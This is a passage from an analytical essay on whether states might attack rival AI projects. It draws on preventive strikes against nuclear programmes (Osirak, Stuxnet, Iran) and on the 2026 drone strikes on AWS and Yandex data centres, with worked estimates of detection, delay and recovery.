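| Checks that must agree | Dangerous sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of missing a dangerous site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% | 27% |

Three checks make the alarms fairly trustworthy, but the service now misses more than a quarter of the dangerous sites, and each check takes time. The alarms are also only this trustworthy if the checks' errors are independent. Two agencies that study the same satellite photographs are likely to make the same mistakes, and a successful deception by the rival could fool every agency.

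A service could instead watch only the few sites where leading developers work. If it watches 20 sites and two of them are dangerous, checking each site once produces an average of 1.8 real alarms and 0.9 false ones, so two-thirds are real. This is closer to what a sensible agency would do, since the leading developers are publicly known. However, it would not find a project hidden somewhere else.

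### Iraq and the fear of a hidden programme

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) explains why a state might go to war over a threat it cannot confirm. The standard theory of preventive war takes shifts in power as given, but in this paper a state chooses to invest in new weapons, and the investment takes time to pay off. If a rival can see the investment, it can deter it by threatening war. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to build the weapons secretly and reveal them once it is too late for the rival to object. The rival understands this temptation and may attack on suspicion alone.

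An example with invented numbers shows why visibility matters. A secret project costs 10 and is worth 50 if the rival doesn't notice it. If the rival notices, it attacks, and the owner loses the project and suffers a further 40 of damage. When the chance of detection is *d*, the project's expected value is 50(1 − *d*) − 40*d* − 10, or 40 − 90*d*, so it is worth attempting only if *d* is below about 44%. Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% would deter the project and give the rival less reason to attack on suspicion alone.

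Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In a debate published as *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), they argue that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would have been a large and sudden shift in power, while the United States expected few losses in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had shaken the administration's confidence that its intelligence agencies would spot a danger in time. UN inspectors returned to Iraq, but their findings were ambiguous, and Iraq could not prove that it had no weapons programme. North Korea did have a weapons programme, but it could have done terrible damage to American allies with conventional weapons, and the United States did not attack it.

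Debs and Monteiro connect the invasion of Iraq with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. If an attack is sure to remove the danger, a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies it when the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the attack. Someone who believes that a rival's superintelligence would mean national extinction could easily believe that it meets this threshold, and would then attack on evidence as poor as the alarms in the first row of the table. But the calculation also depends on estimating correctly how bad the attack and its aftermath would be. The political scientist David Lake objected in the same debate that the Bush administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq after the invasion.

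Lake also doubted that uncertainty caused the war. He thought officials were convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons, and that Saddam Hussein encouraged the suspicion to deter Iran and his enemies at home. Debs and Monteiro answer that officials were not certain Iraq had a programme, but could not rule one out. Scholars still dispute whether the administration was mainly seeking security or American primacy, according to *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023). If it was seeking primacy, we can learn much less from the case about hidden weapons. Debs and Monteiro also developed their theory partly to explain Iraq, so the war isn't an independent test of it.

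The theory still implies that suspicion alone should not lead to open war between the United States and China over AI. Both resemble North Korea more than Iraq, because attacking either would be extremely dangerous for the attacker. Covert sabotage is less dangerous, and a government might well attempt it on weak evidence. An AI developer would also find it even harder than Iraq did to prove its innocence, because inspectors looking for a nuclear programme can at least test for traces of uranium.

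### Inspecting data centres and tracking chips

If governments attack partly because they can't see what their rivals are doing, better inspection should make attacks less likely. It would also support the international agreements that some writers want. Koopmanschap and Barten divide inspection into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips obey the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that someone has already hidden. They consider the first two feasible, since only a few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could shut down a whole site by cutting its power. Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, and it will get harder as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, work that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today will take about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect.

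*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that inspectors could visit data centres now, but that the most demanding checks, meant to catch an owner who is actively deceiving them, are not yet feasible. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would combine visits with security cameras, suppliers' records and searches for hidden rooms.

It is harder to check what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. Methods like this work only on clusters that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a cheat could develop new algorithms in a small secret data centre, or disguise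 forbidden work as permitted work.

Brundage suggests that because a chip can do only so many calculations a second, its owner could account for nearly all of them, leaving little unexplained "dark compute". The share accounted for would have to be very high. If the owner of Colossus 2 accounted for 95% of its compute, the remaining 5% would equal about 74,000 H100s, which is almost as much compute as Horinger has.

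The measure closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, is much simpler. It would require exporters of advanced American chips to have some way of checking where the chips are. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's association called such requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

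Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. Nvidia had also announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software. Location checks would help against smuggling, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips are probably not secure enough to stop an owner from faking a location. Even a chip in an approved location could be used for prohibited work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that export checks would at least let governments try out methods they might later need for an international agreement.

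All of this would show the United States where its exported chips went, but it would not give China any information about American laboratories. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks in November, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to handle emergencies such as one country's AI agent breaking into the other's computers. The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show them how close the other was to superintelligence.

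### Would a faster race be safer?

In her chapter of the collection, Kreps says she would rather shorten the period of doubt. She compares the years before AGI with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's abilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A state that can't tell whether a rival's new technology is for defence or attack will assume the worst. She therefore wants faster development, with enough openness for rivals to follow it. Laboratories could keep their code secret but would publish test results and roughly how much compute they used. She also hopes AGI itself would help governments predict how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid misunderstandings.

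Brundage thinks speed is part of the danger. Companies in a hurry cut corners, and he notes that by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. The ideas and agreements that made the Cold War more stable took decades to develop, but the balance in AI can change within weeks.

The disagreement is partly about how much speed raises the risk in each year. Suppose a slow race lasts 20 years with a 2% chance of an attack each year, for a total risk of about 33%. A five-year race with the same annual risk has a total risk of about 10%. But if the faster pace raises the annual risk to 8%, the total is about 34%, and the shorter race is no safer. Racing four times as fast therefore reduces the total risk only if the annual risk rises less than about fourfold.

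Openness is the part of Kreps's proposal that would keep the annual risk down, and also the part governments seem least willing to accept. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. After the September summit, President Trump said the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up". He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most measurements suggest. The race is therefore fast but not open, which is much closer to what Brundage fears than to what Kreps recommends.

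Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are even roughly right, little of that long period of doubt remains, so a faster race could not shorten it much. It would mostly take away time that a frightened government needs to check whether its alarm is justified.

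## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved, and where the comparison fails

Governments have often had to decide, on uncertain evidence, whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme, and those decisions are the closest precedent for an attack on AI. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. None of the target countries had nuclear weapons yet. Such countries were attacked more than a dozen times, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which continues the history to Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

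Attacks and serious plans to attack were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. If past conflict had no effect, chance alone would produce a result as strong as the one found about once in 200 tries. Another team later got the same numbers from the original data and code, which rules out a slip in the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

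More surprisingly, neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers, as Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported in an earlier version of the paper. Some cases suggest otherwise. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Governments also dropped many other plans. Most of the examples in the table come from Fuhrmann.

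| When | Who considered attacking | Target | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China's nuclear plants | The likely military cost, and doubts about the benefit |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor | Israel destroyed Egypt's air force first |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | A South African nuclear plant | The United States would not help |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Fear of condemnation, among other reasons |
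| 1994 | United States | North Korea's nuclear plants | The likely military cost, and then a deal |

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) notes that only two attacks on nuclear programmes had taken place in peacetime, both by Israel. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Their forecast failed when Israel attacked in June 2025. But Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other twice in 2024, so the theory behind the forecast held up fairly well.

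### Norway and China

In the Second World War the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which German scientists needed for the kind of reactor they were trying to build. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs damaged it in February 1943, and Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it that November, which set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies needed four operations over about 15 months to deal with one plant, in an occupied country where many people wanted to help them. They did not know at the time that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

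President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options his government discussed included using tactical nuclear weapons against China's plants and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

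A State Department study the next year argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little, and that a strike might miss plants the United States did not know about. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather see China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the following month. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike based on their understanding of the programme might well have hit the wrong plants.

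Johnson's advisers put *L*, the harm from the shift in power in the earlier formula, much lower than Kennedy had. They also doubted that an attack would remove much of the danger. Kennedy's fear was sincere. China did go on to build an arsenal, but the United States has lived with it for more than sixty years. A president alarmed about a rival's AI could be overestimating the harm, as Kennedy did, though nobody can be sure in advance.

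### Osirak and the programme that followed

Israel began working against Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor well before bombing it. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at a French factory in April 1979, and may have murdered engineers who worked for Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

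Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later said that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay, because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could make about 1 kilogram a year, and Israel estimated 8. Even the most advanced compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken five years to make at the CIA's rate and less than eight months at Israel's. Iraq would also have had to move fuel rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, in front of technicians from the country that supplied the fuel.

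Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also forced it to take a harder and slower technical route. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

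Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a weapon, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several people have accused of exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer's account is probably more reliable on this point.

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several problems of weapon design, which they would have faced whether or not Israel had bombed the reactor. The raid probably did slow the plutonium route. But according to an estimate Reiter cites, Iraq might have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 if the Gulf War and the inspections after it had not ended the programme. According to the Modern War Institute,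 the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this kind of outcome the "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

Israel's 2007 raid on Syria is a better example of success. Syria bulldozed the ruins and, as far as outsiders know, never tried again. But it had relied on North Korean help and had little nuclear industry of its own. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, whereas one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to complete its programme. In AI, the United States and China are both at an advanced stage.

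### Stuxnet

The closest nuclear equivalent to spoiling a training run is the Stuxnet worm, which secretly altered the equipment controlling the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges and may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, judged that the worm failed if the aim was to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but may have succeeded for a while if the aim was to break a limited number without being noticed.

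Most later estimates of Stuxnet's effect are modest. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that it at best "produced only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate", in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. It might have grown faster without the worm, but these figures rule out lasting damage to the programme.

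Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports an argument by Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran by exposing security weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. An AI developer that traced a ruined training run to sabotage would similarly learn of weaknesses in its own security. Still, Stuxnet killed nobody and did not start a war, so a government that wanted to delay a rival by only a few months might consider such an attack worthwhile.

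### Iran since June 2025

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025, and the United States joined near the end, dropping 12 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A first report by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months (Fortune, 2025), while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the delay was years (NewsNation, *US strikes set Iran's nuclear program back years*, 2025).

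American intelligence agencies later settled on a figure between these. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Arab News, 2026) reports that they thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months before the strikes and in nine months to a year afterwards, a delay of about six months.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. According to *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, by the American think tank CSIS, the damage was significant if measured by how long Iran would need to restore its programme. But Iran would not need to restore everything to build one bomb. It had already enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that a bomb needs. That is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, and it may well have survived underground.

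In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and by May American intelligence had not changed its estimate. American forces had mostly hit conventional military targets, and there were few important nuclear targets left that they could easily destroy. The war has killed 23 American service members, and Iran responded by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

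The estimate could be too low, because Israel has also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". According to research described by Inkstick, however, killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make a country want the bomb more.

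The attacks have also made it much harder to find out what Iran is doing. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 they still could not say where the 440 kilograms were, or another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The State Department has offered $20 million for information.

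Meanwhile, Iran has increased construction at Pickaxe Mountain, a deep underground site near the Natanz enrichment plant. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction there than in any earlier year. On 26 November President Trump named the site as the first target if strikes resumed, but said that the United States had seen no real activity there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). Satellite images cannot show whether Iran has put centrifuges inside.

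In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that bombing Iran would work because the country had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough experts to rebuild. All three reasons look sound today. The loss of inspections is a particular problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want both inspections and a standing threat of sabotage. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks. A government that expected sabotage would have the same reason to keep AI inspectors out.

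### Uranium and chips

A bomb needs material that is scarce and easy to count. The American government has considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan, another of Iran's nuclear sites, to remove the uranium believed to be there. That would be extremely dangerous, but soldiers could carry a few hundred kilograms. They could not carry away a training cluster, and if an attacker destroyed one, the developer could rent other chips, because they are ordinary commercial goods. The few factories that make advanced chips are more like the plant in Norway.

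A developer's trained models are the closest equivalent to Iran's uranium, because both remain after the buildings are destroyed and let the owner continue without starting again. Unlike uranium, however, model weights can be backed up.

Stolen weights are also easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because the thief needs only chips, not a reactor or an enrichment plant that takes years to build. In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, Kreps contrasts nuclear hardware, which outsiders can see and count, with code, which its owner can copy and conceal. This makes an attack on AI less useful. It also means a frightened rival could copy the weights instead of attacking, whereas copying the Osirak reactor would not have made Israel safer.

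### Thresholds and delays

A rival that means to strike a nuclear programme has a fairly clear deadline, because attacking a country becomes far more dangerous once it has a working bomb. Israel wanted to hit Osirak before the reactor started up, partly because bombing it later could have spread radiation over Baghdad. AI has no comparable deadline, which relieves some of the pressure to strike but also means that a worried government never reaches a point when it can stop considering an attack.

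The contrast is imperfect because Iran spent years close to a bomb without building one, much as a laboratory might come close to automating its research. But American analysts could express the danger in months, based on known amounts of uranium and the output of known machines. Nobody has an equally reliable way to estimate how many months a laboratory is from superintelligence.

A short delay would also matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme, which makes attacks on AI look more attractive by comparison. Iran has been enriching uranium for about twenty years, so a delay of six months changes little unless someone uses the time to make a deal. But if an attack delayed American AI developers by six months while Chinese developers kept up their usual pace, most of the American lead of about seven months would disappear.

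The comparison assumes an attacker could delay the much larger AI industry by a similar amount. Iraq and Syria each had one main nuclear facility when Israel attacked them. Even Iran had only three working enrichment plants, and it took two air forces to destroy or badly damage all three.

### Private companies as targets

Governments ran all the weapons programmes described here, while private companies build frontier AI and sell it to millions of customers. An attack on a data centre would disrupt hospitals, banks and other businesses, including some in countries outside the dispute, and might even cut off service to the attacker's own citizens.

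Civilian status may not protect AI companies as much as one would hope. Osirak was officially a civilian research reactor, monitored by IAEA inspectors, when Israel bombed it. In the 1980s Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection, but no treaty does the same for data centres, which have only the general legal protection given to civilian property.

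Private ownership could also change what happens after an attack. Saddam Hussein could multiply his nuclear budget by 25 because he wanted a bomb and nobody could stop him. A company's investors might decide not to rebuild if insurers refused to cover another site. But the government could pay for rebuilding and put the work under military control. The attacker would then face a secret state programme instead of a commercial laboratory, much as Israel faced one in Iraq after 1981.

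Bombing sometimes helped by frightening suppliers, as when France refused to rebuild Osirak. This would probably not work against an American target, because the United States and its allies make most of the equipment and would have good reason to replace it. It might work against China, but the United States already limits what China can buy.

### Targets that could answer with nuclear weapons

None of the attacks described so far targeted a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The closest case in Fuhrmann's history came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. Israel already had nuclear weapons, but Iraq was at war and was trying to draw Israel in, not to stop it from becoming stronger later.

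During their 1969 border conflict with China, Soviet leaders seriously considered a preventive attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China had few bombs and little means of delivering them. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike, but Moscow chose to negotiate. Since a superpower held back from attacking an arsenal that small, an attack on the American or Chinese homeland today looks much less likely.

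Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack on important military assets. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to destroy Russian bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, so it had far less to lose than a country at peace.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, but their data include only targets without nuclear weapons. Their finding therefore does not show that China or the United States would be as willing to risk nuclear retaliation.

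The strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran also differ from MAIM, which requires a state that is behind to restrain the leader. Except in Iran's 1980 raid on Osirak, which did little damage, the attackers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep a rival from getting them. That weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison of MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran. The nuclear record fits better with Burdette and Demelash's finding about attacks to preserve a monopoly.

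Norway is a partial exception, because the Allies feared that Germany was ahead of them. But they were already at war with Germany, so bombing one more factory added almost nothing to their risks.

### What carries over to AI

Existing wars probably matter for attacks on AI, as they did for nuclear programmes. Most attacks on nuclear sites took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, as did Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026. A government that would never start a war over a training cluster might still bomb one during a war. In his chapter of the collection, Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its opponent. The attacker's leaders would not need to believe in superintelligence to do so.

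Attacks on AI, like those on nuclear programmes, would have to be repeated, which is a much bigger problem when the target is a nuclear power. The Allies attacked the Norwegian plant several times, and the United States is openly considering another round of strikes on Iran. Suppose that each attack delays a rival's AI by six months and carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. A two-year delay would take four attacks, with a combined risk of about 34%. An attacker would accept that risk only if it expected to use the two years to make a fifth attack unnecessary, for example by reaching an agreement or gaining a lead of its own.

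Attacks are also likely to make AI developers more secretive, as they did Iraq and Iran. This might happen even faster in AI, because a laboratory can stop publishing and withdraw its models from sale in a day, while Iran has needed years to tunnel into a mountain. The attacker would then face a more determined rival and have worse evidence than before when deciding whether to attack again.

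## Could attacks on data centres or chip factories stop an AI project?

Attacks on nuclear programmes usually delayed rather than ended them, but a data centre is a very different target from a reactor. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026, when Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's.

### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. American and Israeli forces had just killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior officials. Iran retaliated against American bases and against airports, hotels and energy sites in neighbouring countries, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

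The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. They disrupted about 60 AWS services, along with banking, payment and delivery apps. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that one can take over if another fails. Iran hit two of the three Emirati zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard recovery plans.

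Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify how such sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American armed forces run some of their work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that Iran very probably did not know whether these particular buildings handled any of that work. It suggests that Iran mainly wanted to send a message to America's supporters, and perhaps to frighten investors away from the Gulf.

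On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed further strikes, on Oracle's data centre in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). They called the Bahrain strike retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). AWS did lose a second Bahrain zone that month, which took its whole Bahrain region offline. In July the Guards said they had destroyed the Bahrain site in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. AWS's status page did not confirm this, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

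Recovery has been slow. At the end of April, Amazon expected it to take several more months, and 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that AWS announced in September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Part of this delay must be due to the war, since a company has little reason to rush equipment to a place that Iran may hit again.

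The attacks have changed the Gulf's AI projects more than they have slowed them. Work on more than $100 billion of major projects has generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes how the United States widened the Emirates' access to advanced chips in July. But some developers' boards have become more cautious about new commitments, and Iranian officials renewed their threats in October.

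The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The Emirates will probably split the rest of the campus among many sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

### Cheap weapons and expensive targets

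A Shahed drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000 by common estimates. Stargate UAE will cost about $30 billion for one gigawatt, or $30 million per megawatt. Even at the higher drone price, one megawatt costs as much as 600 drones. An attacker also doesn't have to hit the chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline.

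The Gulf strikes therefore show that a middling military power can shut down data centres cheaply, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such attacks could stop an AI project. Iran hit ordinary cloud sites in a war that had already begun, and slowing AI was not among its stated aims. A bank's app fails as soon as its data centre does, but a developer can pause a training run and resume it elsewhere.

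### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine came closer to attacking an AI project in October 2026, when its drones hit three data centres in four days, all owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Two of them housed the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its language models. Drones also hit the bank Sber's data centre and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

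Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), a republished article, gives early assessments from four specialists who thought Yandex's computing had suffered serious damage. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so smoke from a fire can carry soot onto the circuit boards, where it causes short circuits. Cleaning the machines might take months, and replacing ruined chips might take years because of shortages.

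On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer sites (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down the damage, and the machines were still switched off at the time. But the specialists were judging the damage from outside. If Yandex is right, it lost weeks or months of training and few or none of its best chips.

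These are small machines by current standards. One of the three had 1,088 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so the machine equals fewer than 400 H100s, compared with nearly 1.5 million at Colossus 2. Lorries can move a few hundred servers in days, but moving Colossus 2 would be a major construction project.

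Ukraine gave retaliation as its reason for striking Russian data centres, although CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presents one of the strikes as an attack on Russian AI. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian data centres for a month, and *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reported that President Zelensky called the strike on Yandex's Kaluga site "our tit-for-tat response". Both sides had already moved from oil refineries to ports and warehouses, and data centres were the next economic target. Nobody has yet publicly bombed a data centre to stop a rival from building more powerful AI.

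### What survives when a site is lost

A leading developer's compute sits on several campuses, so no single strike could destroy most of it. Training can also be split between sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, and Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work together. In one common method, each site trains an identical copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned. For a model the size of Kimi K3, one exchange could involve sending 5.6 terabytes, which would take about 4.5 seconds over a connection carrying 10 terabits a second. Splitting the work this way is somewhat less efficient, but if one site fails, the developer can continue more slowly with the others.

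Developers also save copies of the weights throughout a training run, because chips often fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but the chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time. A developer whose data centre was bombed would recover in much the same way, by loading the latest saved copy onto other chips.

Restoring from a backup works only if the backup is somewhere safe. AWS customers in Bahrain lost data for good if they had kept it only there. The founder of a small Russian dating app could not reach his backup after the Yandex strikes because it was in Yandex's cloud too. Ukraine did better when a Russian cruise missile hit a government data centre in 2022, because it had already begun moving government data to servers abroad. Copying several terabytes of weights to another country is cheap, though every extra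 copy gives thieves another target.

Finished models and most of what a developer has learned about training would also survive an attack on a cluster. The developer would therefore mainly lose computing time, and how much would depend on how quickly it could find other chips.

### How long replacement would take

Chips may be easier to replace than the equipment that powers them, provided the factories are still running. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles in a year, factories make as many chips that year as existed at its start. Replacing the chips at a site that held 5% of the initial stock would then take 5% of the year's output, or less than three weeks' production. A rich developer could pay for priority delivery or rent chips already installed elsewhere.

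Large transformers are scarcer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average wait for one in the United States was about two and a half years in 2025. In an emergency, the government could redirect transformers meant for other buyers, and small gas turbines can power a site in the meantime. xAI built the first version of its Colossus cluster in 122 days, partly by using temporary generators.

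A victim that cannot buy chips freely would find it much harder to recover. Sanctions prevent Yandex from legally buying new A100s, and American export controls would make it hard for a Chinese developer to replace lost Nvidia chips. Destroying clusters would therefore probably do more lasting harm to China than to the United States. This is a problem for the theory of mutual sabotage, which requires the country that is behind to be able to restrain the leader.

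A rough estimate with invented numbers shows how the delay grows with the number of sites lost. Suppose a developer has ten equal sites and uses half its compute for research, including training, and half for customers. If research speed is proportional to compute, and all the lost sites return at the end of the replacement period, the delay is the share of research compute lost multiplied by the time to replace it.

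| Sites lost | Months to replace them | Delay if research and customers share the loss (months) | Delay if research has priority (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 24 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 32.4 | 28.8 |

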